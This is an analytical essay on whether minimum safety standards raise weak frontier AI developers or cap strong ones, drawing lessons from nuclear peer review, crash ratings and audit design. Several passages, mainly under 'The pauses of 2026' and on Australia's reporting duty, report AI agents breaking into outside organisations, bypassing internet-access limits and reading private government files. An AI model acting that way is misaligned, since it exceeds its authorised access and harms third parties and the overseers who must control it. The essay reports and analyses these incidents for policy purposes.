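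*Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's 1994 book about nuclear safety after Three Mile Island, presents INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to the utilities' shared risk that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. The small number of utilities helped. In 2011, 26 companies ran all 104 American reactors, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*, so their chief executives could meet in one room and know whose plant was doing badly. Petroleum News reported that the commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a similar body for the oil industry, but acknowledged that the model would need rethinking for an industry so fragmented and diverse.

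Secrecy probably makes plant staff more willing to admit faults, because competitors, lawyers and journalists won't see the evaluation. But it stops outsiders from checking the grades. INPO said in 2007 that the number of plants rated 1 or 2 had stayed about the same while its standards rose. Without the evaluations, researchers can't tell whether plants improved as fast as the standards or evaluators simply kept giving similar numbers of good grades.

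Plant performance improved. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum possible output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91% and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Every operator belonged to INPO, so there was no comparison group. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from NEI, the industry's trade association, also credits the federal regulator and the utilities' own safety culture for later gains. The evaluations did not prevent every serious lapse. In 2002 INPO reported that shortfalls in safety culture had contributed to the deterioration of the reactor vessel's lid at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio.

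INPO also rewards good performance with lighter monitoring. In an interview, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), the INPO executive said that just under 70% of its stations were in the lightest of four monitoring categories and that INPO wanted 90% there by 2030. If INPO reaches that target without raising the requirements, the category will do little to distinguish the best plants, much like a good rating on the old side-impact test.

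Peer pressure is weaker on companies that have not joined. Camacho found that in April 2026 only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors was in INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the other eight, said it was too early to commit to a framework designed for larger reactors. Meanwhile, the federal regulator was planning fewer plant inspections, partly because it considered the industry's own safety culture strong.

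### Who reads the grade and who pays for it

Grades above a minimum seem to work when someone whose opinion matters to the organisation reads them. Carmakers redesigned 97 vehicles because they expected ratings to affect sales, and utility executives had to answer to one another and their insurer for their ratings. If buyers ask only whether a supplier is certified, as many do with SOC 2 reports, adding a higher tier will not change much.

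The test also has to change once most organisations do well on it, and the rater should not earn more by giving better grades. Insurers fund IIHS and save money when cars protect people better. INPO's members pay dues based on how many plant sites and reactors they have, regardless of their ratings. But utility executives make up most or all of INPO's board, so its independence depends partly on their fear of one another's accidents. Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, argues instead that INPO is a monopoly that pursues safety without weighing the cost, and that the large utilities that control it have little reason to welcome new competitors.

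### Scores, tiers and surprise tests

The way a rater reports results also affects how organisations try to game them.

| Design | Likely gaming |
|---|---|
| Continuous score | Collecting the cheapest points, whether or not they matter |
| Few tiers | Stopping at a threshold, or giving up if the next one is too far away |
| Many tiers | Disputing or manipulating single points |
| Unannounced tests | Finding out in advance when the tester will come or what the test will cover |

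A continuous score gives companies no threshold to stop at, but it makes the weight of each item more important. If a company gets as many points for publishing a security policy as for testing its backups, it will probably publish the policy first.

Adding tiers brings the next reward closer but makes measurement error more likely to put a firm in the wrong tier. Suppose an assessor's scores have a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. A firm in the middle of a tier 10 points wide will land in the wrong tier about 10% of the time. If the tier is only 2 points wide, that will happen about 74% of the time, and the firm may gain more from arguing with the assessor than from improving. Anyone designing tiers, including the assurance levels proposed for AI audits, therefore needs to know how accurate the assessors are.

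Unannounced tests make it harder to prepare only what the tester will see, but they may require a larger reward. Suppose it costs $50 a car to strengthen one side, and a good crash rating is worth $150 a car. If the manufacturer knows that the test covers only the driver's side, it will strengthen that side and gain $100 a car. If the tester chooses a side at random after the car goes on sale, strengthening one side brings an average gain of $25 and strengthening both brings $50, so the manufacturer will strengthen both sides.

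If the rating is worth only $80, the manufacturer would still strengthen the driver's side under the announced test, for a gain of $30. Under the random test, it would lose $10 on average by strengthening one side and $20 by strengthening both, so it would strengthen neither.

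## Frontier AI developers: how far apart their safety practices are

Frontier AI developers, which build the most advanced models, began writing safety rules for themselves before any law required it. A common standard could improve safety practices at the companies with the weakest rules, limit them at the companies with the strongest, or do both. Which happens depends on how far apart the companies are now and why the careful ones take more care.

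### What a frontier AI framework contains

A frontier AI framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards they require. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" level for biology if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI commits not to release such a model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the "Critical" level, which includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, the commitment also covers the model's development.

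METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 policies that companies had published by December 2025.

| Element | Frameworks that contain it |
|---|---:|
| Safeguards against misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Oversight of whether the company follows its framework | 12 |
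| Plans for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security against theft of the model | 11 |
| Capability levels that trigger safeguards | 9 |
| A timetable for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

All 12 companies say how they will update their frameworks, but Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI do not say when they would stop developing a model. These totals make the companies look more alike than they are, because METR counts an element even if the commitment is weak.

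### No company leads on everything

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. It scores lower for saying that the company "may" do something than for saying it "will". METR found that every framework covers oversight, but seven companies scored 0% on one part of it, internal audit.

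Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, the Emirati company G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best element of each rival.

| Group of criteria | Median company | Best company | Best elements combined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
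| Safeguards | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Measuring and judging risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

Even Anthropic could gain 20 points by adopting practices that other developers already use. It scored 75% for having an executive responsible for its framework and 10% for a safety advisory committee, while OpenAI scored 0% and 90% respectively. A standard that required both practices would improve both companies, but one that only matched the median framework would require little of either and let each drop the part it does best.

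AI companies can probably copy governance practices more easily than methods of measuring risk. Banks and nuclear operators have had risk committees for decades, but nobody has an established way to decide how much risk from an AI model is acceptable, so a detailed rule could lock in a poor method. Even governance may not transfer neatly. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) points out that frontier AI is the main product at Anthropic and OpenAI but one of many at Google, Microsoft and Meta.

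These scores measure what companies wrote, so a company that publishes little will score badly even if it is careful, and promising a lot can earn a careless one a good score. For instance, xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them. Companies outside the five leading developers had the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria, perhaps because ambitious promises are less of a burden for companies whose models are less dangerous. SaferAI, where the researchers worked, had also helped G42 write its framework.

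### Grades for practice

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than the frameworks. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including safety tests, whistleblower protection and known harms, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table compares the overall scores with those in the previous edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025). A score of 2.0 is a C, and 4.3 is the maximum.

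| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 |

The gap between the average score of the top three companies and that of the other five graded both times grew from 1.28 to 1.48. This was because the weaker companies' scores fell, not because the leaders improved. Some of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added a reviewer, an indicator on serious incidents and another on military use. Reviewers also had less evidence about xAI, which had answered the institute's survey before but did not this time.

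Like Stelling and colleagues, the institute mostly has to rely on what companies say about themselves. Some indicators are also doubtful measures of safety. Companies get credit for answering the institute's own survey, and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A developer could reject that call and still test its models carefully.

The index identifies gaps even at the leading companies. None had run controlled trials of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm. Only OpenAI disclosed when outside testing took place relative to its staff's use of new models, and it said the testing finished after a period of broad internal use.

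### Who followed the first mover

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, this encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones "within a few months". OpenAI did so that year, but Google DeepMind took eight months.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all produced a first version in February 2025, nine months after the summit and about 17 months after Anthropic published its own. Because the four companies acted in the same month, the pledge probably influenced them more than Anthropic's example did.

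Stelling and colleagues name six signatories of the pledge that had not published a framework, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Mistral and Z.ai still had none when the Future of Life Institute collected its evidence two years after the Seoul summit. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never signed, had none either.

Laws may have prompted further improvements. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as deadlines approached under American and European rules, chiefly California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. But the companies' models were also becoming more dangerous, which gave them a reason to write more regardless of the rules.

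### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In its first framework, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. According to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do.

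*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains the company's main reason. The risk of a catastrophe depends on what all frontier developers do, and Anthropic argues that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. The argument has some force, because if the most careful developer stops and the others don't, less careful companies will still build the same dangerous models.

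The new version was weaker only in some respects. The institute's reviewers credited Anthropic with outside reviews of its risk reports, and Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B- between the two editions. A company can therefore drop its most demanding promise and still get a better grade for the whole document.

xAI and Google DeepMind also retreated from earlier commitments. In August 2025 xAI changed "would" to "may" in several commitments and dropped a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. In September 2025 Google DeepMind removed a measurable example, a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress, from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic explained its change at length, while xAI and Google DeepMind gave no clear justification for theirs.

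Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) read the institute's findings as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had a durable replacement. Anthropic's stated reason for retreating was its rivals' behaviour, not a lower legal requirement, so the retreat does not show a compliance ceiling. It also makes a future ceiling harder to detect, because if companies cut back after a new law, they may only be continuing this decline.

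### Clauses that let a company match its rivals

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of 13 companies with safety frameworks consider other companies' models when judging their own risks. In October 2024, Anthropic added a clause under which it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Its 2023 framework had allowed this only in an "extreme emergency". Google DeepMind and OpenAI added their own versions of the clause in 2025, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had related wording in their first frameworks.

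OpenAI's clause has the most detailed conditions. Before relaxing its safeguards, the company must rigorously confirm that a rival has released or developed such a model without comparable safeguards, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

Anthropic and OpenAI argue that their safeguards achieve less once an equally capable model is available without them. This is most plausible for deliberate misuse, because a terrorist blocked by one company can go to another. Williams and colleagues point out that even then, the terrorist has to know about the less protected model and be able to switch to it, and that two unprotected models might be more useful together than either alone.

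The argument fails for accidents that become more common as more people use a model. Suppose an unprotected chatbot seriously harms one user in a million. A rival with 10 million users harms 10 people. If a company with 100 million users drops its safeguards to match, it harms another 100.

If six companies in turn each accept a 5% rise in total risk, the total rises by 34%, even though none of them considered its own increase large. These clauses let the least careful company set the level for the rest, whereas Japan's Top Runner programme bases its target on the best product on sale.

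Williams and colleagues give no example of a company using its clause, and using one properly would be hard. A company would need to know how capable the rival's model is and which safeguards it has, and rivals keep much of that secret. Developers struggle to judge even their own models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections while still unsure whether the model had reached the level that required them.

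### The pauses of 2026

Later in 2026, the companies did more than these weakened promises would suggest. In July, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

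In September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal safety tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

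No outside standard appears to have required these steps, so leading developers have reasons to be careful besides meeting a minimum. Fear of lawsuits, regulators and further break-ins would have been enough. But most of the pauses followed incidents, so they are better evidence of how companies react to failures than of how well they prevent them.

Pauses of a few weeks don't contradict Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge, because a company that stops briefly to repair its own systems falls behind much less than one that halts indefinitely while rivals continue. Earlier in the year, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced rivals in several countries stopped at the same time under verifiable terms.

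### Whether a race to the top needs a floor

Anthropic calls its strategy a "race to the top". It hopes to show that a leading developer can also be careful, making safety a competitive advantage that others have to match. This can work for faults that customers notice. If a coding assistant deletes users' files, those users may switch to a rival, so every developer has a reason to fix such faults quickly. Customers have much less reason to leave a developer whose model might help a stranger build a weapon.

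The spread of frameworks partly supports the strategy. Other companies did copy Anthropic, but Meta took almost a year and a half, and four of the nine companies in the 2026 index had no framework. Competition can also push standards down, as the clauses about rivals show. Critics therefore argue that a race to the top also needs a minimum standard that every developer must meet.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose common minimum thresholds that companies would be free to exceed with stricter ones. The companies' current thresholds are hard to compare. OpenAI's "High" level for cyberattacks and Google DeepMind's only cyberattack level describe roughly the same harm, while version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. A common minimum could improve safety practices at the leading companies as well as at those behind them. If Anthropic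 gave up its pledge because its rivals would not stop, a rule that made them stop would remove that reason.

A minimum could also make the competitor clauses easier to use. Suppose a leader's safeguards score 90 out of 100 and a rival's score 20. The leader's clause would let it drop to just above 20, but it stays at 90 because it cannot confirm the rival's score. Now suppose a regulator requires everyone to score at least 50 and certifies the rival at exactly 50. The rival has improved by 30 points, but the leader can now confirm the rival's score, so its clause would let it drop to 51.

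## Frontier AI rules: which would raise weak developers and which would cap strong ones

A minimum standard for all AI developers could strengthen a leading developer's safeguards or allow them to weaken, depending on its details. Four details mattered repeatedly in other industries: what the rule specifies, who updates it, who pays the auditor, and what legal protection a company gets by complying.

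The table applies the four questions to seven laws, plans and agreements as they stood in late November 2026.

| Instrument and status | What it fixes | Who updates it | Who pays the auditor | Legal benefit of complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (in use) | Steps for managing risk, some with state-of-the-art methods | The EU's AI Office, with developers and experts | The developer | A recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act |
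| California's SB 53 (in force) | Publishing a framework and following it | Each developer, and the legislature | No audit required | None |
| California's SB 813 (signed) | Who qualifies as a state-designated auditor | A state agency | Usually the developer | A court may take an audit into account |
| White House accord (signed, voluntary) | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | Unclear | Presumably the developer | None apparent |
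| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Model tests, incident reports, auditors' qualifications | The authority itself | Undecided | None announced |
| California's expert recommendations (not law) | Baseline standards and compulsory testing | The state | The developer, though the state might choose the auditor | None announced |
| Australia's plan (no bill yet) | Six broad duties | Government bodies, details undecided | Undecided | None announced |

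### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, and developers that don't sign must show compliance some other way. The duties have applied since August 2025, and under the Act's original timetable the Commission could begin fining developers in August 2026.

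The code lets each developer write its own framework and decide how much risk is acceptable. On its own, that would allow targets as modest as those allowed under SOC 2 or ISO 27001. But for some tasks, including tests for dangerous capabilities, a developer's methods must be at least state of the art, which the code's glossary defines as going beyond accepted best practice. If one developer publishes a better way to bring out a model's hidden abilities, its rivals can no longer defend last year's method by showing that most of the industry still uses it. The wording should therefore raise weak developers' standards without giving strong ones a fixed minimum to fall back to, although a developer that expects publication to raise the requirement may keep an expensive new method to itself.

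The code eases some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already judged safe. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, within a small margin, and the developer must know of no difference that would raise the risk. The developer can then skip some requirements, such as outside evaluation. A model more capable than any before it cannot qualify, so the clause mainly helps developers behind the frontier. It seems unlikely to cap the leaders, but it may let a careless follower skip the evaluation that would have found its model's faults. The comparison also stops working once the benchmarks become too easy, because if both models score 99%, nobody can tell from the scores whether the newer one is more dangerous.

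### SB 53 and the cost of a promise

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's approach to using national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices, but the company need not adopt any particular one. According to the Governor of California (2025), the law penalises non-compliance and directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year. The California Legislature exempted some reports from public records requests, including those on catastrophic risk from models that a company uses internally, so customers cannot use those reports to tell which developers are careful.

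Because the state can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, a developer that promises more takes on more legal risk, much as a software company does when its SOC 2 controls promise to close old accounts within a day. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must have a framework. A developer at that threshold that expected to break one promise every two years would expect to pay at most $500,000 a year, or 0.1% of its revenue. A penalty that small is unlikely to make a strong developer weaken its framework or a weak one write a good one. Bad publicity or a lawsuit that cites the broken promise could matter more.

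SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the Illinois measure is SB 315. To the extent that these also let developers write their own promises, they share SB 53's weakness.

### SB 813 before and after amendment

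As first drafted, SB 813 would have let a developer defend itself against injury lawsuits by showing that a state-approved private body had certified its model. This is close to the safe harbour modelled earlier, which raised the laggard's standards but led the leader to cut back.

The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 gives audited developers much weaker protection. GovBuddy's *SB 813* reproduces the enacted text, under which an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. An injured person can still win against an audited developer, so the developer has a reason to do more than the auditor checks.

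The wording is flawed, though, because it makes an audit relevant if it was done in line with a recognised standard, whatever the auditor found. A court could presumably look at the findings too, but a company might still hope that a cheap audit would count in its favour. Mondaq calls the meaning of the phrase unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

SB 813 creates a class of state-designated auditors, called independent verification organisations, but does not require any developer to have an audit. A state agency must regularly review the criteria for these auditors, and Newsom has ordered it to publish the criteria by May 2027. The auditors may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. Companies therefore cannot pay more for a favourable result, but auditors still want repeat business. Rif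 Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

The agency must also accept, where practicable, audits that companies obtained for substantially similar requirements. Mondaq mentions SOC 2 as one framework such audits might use, so accepting them could bring in the problems of the SOC 2 market. A companion law, AB 1405, should reduce some of those problems. From January 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with Californian law must register and may not evaluate their own earlier work. Their reports must describe the audit's scope and limitations, so a careful reader might notice a gap like the one in Larkmoor's certificate.

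### What California's experts want next

Newsom released more demanding recommendations on 18 November 2026. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Licensed auditors would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

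The experts also suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to developers instead of letting developers hire them. This proposal comes closest to the changes that made auditors in Gujarat report more truthfully.

The experts also recommended a surcharge on developers' audit fees to fund a public computing service, but this might weaken audits. A 10% surcharge would add $20,000 to a $200,000 audit and $200,000 to a $2 million one, making the shallower audit more attractive. A levy on developers' revenue could raise the same money without that side effect.

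None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Newsom called on Congress and President Trump to adopt California's framework or use it as "a floor, not a ceiling". Here the phrase means that other governments may pass stricter rules, which does not ensure that companies will do more than the rules require.

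### Promises the industry makes to itself

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Weak developers have little reason to meet the accord's terms because nobody can enforce them in court, and strong developers have little legal reason to cut back to those terms because the accord appears to offer no immunity. Mistral and DeepSeek, which had the lowest scores in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, did not sign.

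Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three would proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. Their model is FINRA, the industry-funded body that regulates American brokers, but a federal agency oversees FINRA. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have not said how they would enforce their standards.

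Li (2026) reported for Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, that the authority would qualify auditors, support outside tests before a model's release, and specify how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises. Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round. The standard would then mostly cover the three companies with the highest scores in the index and reach few of the weak developers it could raise.

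Li also mentions a worry that the authority could become a barrier to competitors. Leland's model supports this worry, because in it a profession that sets its own minimum will probably set it too high. But three rivals could also agree on a minimum that suits all of them, and none would then look worse than the others for doing no more than it requires.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, which appeared before the three companies' plan became public, compares industry-funded evaluation with the credit ratings that bond issuers paid for before the 2008 financial crisis. Its contributors want companies to fund shared testing tools, but not the work of defining "safe" and "tested". They also want evaluators to have guaranteed access to models. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release but has no legal power to make companies share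 them, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced that frontier developers operating in the country would have to allow independent evaluation. They would also have to keep their systems secure, manage serious risks, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and respond to updated standards. A new regulator would enforce these duties with penalties. However, Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not published a draft bill, a start date or the thresholds for deciding which companies the law would cover.

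The reporting duty addresses a recent failure. In June an OpenAI model got into private files on an Australian government health website. OpenAI didn't tell the government until September, when it wrote to a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

### Four levels of assurance

An outsider learns little from a compulsory audit without knowing how deep it went. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, each giving auditors more access and relying less on trust than the one below. At the lowest, AAL-1, auditors examine a company's systems over a limited period and take much of what they learn on trust. At the highest, AAL-4, they verify the company's claims continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them.

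The levels measure how much confidence an audit deserves, not how safe the company is, so an AAL-3 audit could leave little doubt that a company's safeguards are poor.

Brundage and colleagues warn against granting a liability shield based on a shallow audit. Suppose a shallow audit (AAL-1) costs $1 million, a deep one (AAL-3) costs $8 million, and immunity is worth $20 million to the developer. If either audit earns immunity, the developer gains $19 million from the shallow one and $12 million from the deep one, so it buys the shallow one. If only the deep audit earns immunity, it is worth buying. Even then, an immune developer might cut back on safeguards that the auditors don't examine.

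### Whether to write the rules now

Supporters of immediate binding rules argue that voluntary practice varies too much and that competition erodes it. Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind have weakened their promises, which supports this argument. In Newsom's words, leaving regulation to the companies allows "the fox to guard the henhouse". Some of the companies also want common rules. Stan reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for national and international standards at the UN Security Council in September.

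The case for waiting or legislating lightly is that early rules can entrench weak methods. The Carnegie report calls the choice of when to act an "evidence dilemma", because acting too soon may lock in ineffective policies and acting too late may leave society exposed to serious harm. Singer and colleagues see SB 53 as a way to ease this dilemma. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, government bodies check the companies' claims, and legislators can use what they learn to write better laws. Singer and colleagues do not think SB 53 should be the last such law.

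*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a lack of stable scientific consensus and says that new AI safety practices often fit badly with established risk management and may even undermine it. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute wants to develop best practice with the industry first, which could later inform formal standards, and is not seeking to mandate requirements. The paper also acknowledges that AI progress has outpaced several existing practices. A law that had required those practices would now be out of date, but best practice developed this year could also be out of date before anyone turns it into a standard.

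The argument for waiting is strongest for test methods and danger thresholds. It is much weaker for rules on who chooses the auditor and for the Californian experts' proposal to cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, because neither depends on knowing how to measure an AI model's abilities. A government could adopt both now and leave the choice of tests to guidance that it revises often.

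One commenter in a forum discussion of technical safety standards argued that they spread existing practice but rarely improve the organisations already ahead. That fits Cyber Essentials, but it fits the IIHS small overlap test less well, because established carmakers redesigned their vehicles in response to it. If the commenter is right about AI, a minimum standard would mainly improve companies such as Mistral and DeepSeek, and the leaders would need some other reason to improve.

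### How a pass mark would age

Suppose a law passed in 2027 adopts a fixed test of 100 tasks involved in carrying out a cyberattack. A model that solves 60 or more must have safeguards that block 90% of misuse attempts, while a model that solves fewer needs no safeguards. Suppose also that the harm the best model could do without safeguards quadruples every year, starting at 1 unit in 2027.

| Year | Best model's score | Harm without safeguards | Blocking the law requires | Harm if the developer complies | Blocking needed to limit harm to 1 |
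|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2027 | 50 | 1 | None | 1.0 | None |
| 2028 | 80 | 4 | 90% | 0.4 | 75% |
| 2029 | 98 | 16 | 90% | 1.6 | 93.8% |
| 2030 | 99 | 64 | 90% | 6.4 | 98.4% |

In 2028 the law works well, but by 2030 a fully compliant model could do more than six times as much harm as the unprotected model of 2027. The test also no longer distinguishes between models, because the best ones now solve almost every task. The old minimum of 90% would have become a ceiling, because a developer able to block 98.4% of attempts would get no credit for doing so and might settle for 90%.

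Real tests are likely to become outdated too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry account of how developers run them, offers only "a snapshot of current practices" because the science is advancing fast. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, certification at one point in time fails for systems that keep changing.

If the regulator revised the requirement each year based on the previous year's best model, the 2030 requirement would be 93.8%, and the remaining harm would fall only from 6.4 to about 4. To keep the harm at 1, the regulator would have to test each new model before release, set the requirement from the result, and use harder tasks. A rule could require a new test as soon as any model scored above 90, without waiting for a scheduled review.

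Even with new numbers, developers would still partly control their own scores. The same model might score 55 with simple instructions and 65 with specialised tools and expert prompting. Under this law, only the developer that tests carefully has to pay for safeguards. A fixed pass mark would therefore give companies whose frameworks commit to thorough testing a reason to test less thoroughly. An outside evaluator with guaranteed access could remove much of that temptation by running the test with methods the regulator keeps up to date.

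A revision can also loosen a rule by accident. OpenAI's "High" level for biology compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. If a law instead used the tools available when each model was assessed, every new release would raise the baseline and make the next model look less dangerous. Banning revisions that loosen a rule would prevent this, but it would also keep any requirement that later turned out to be needlessly strict.
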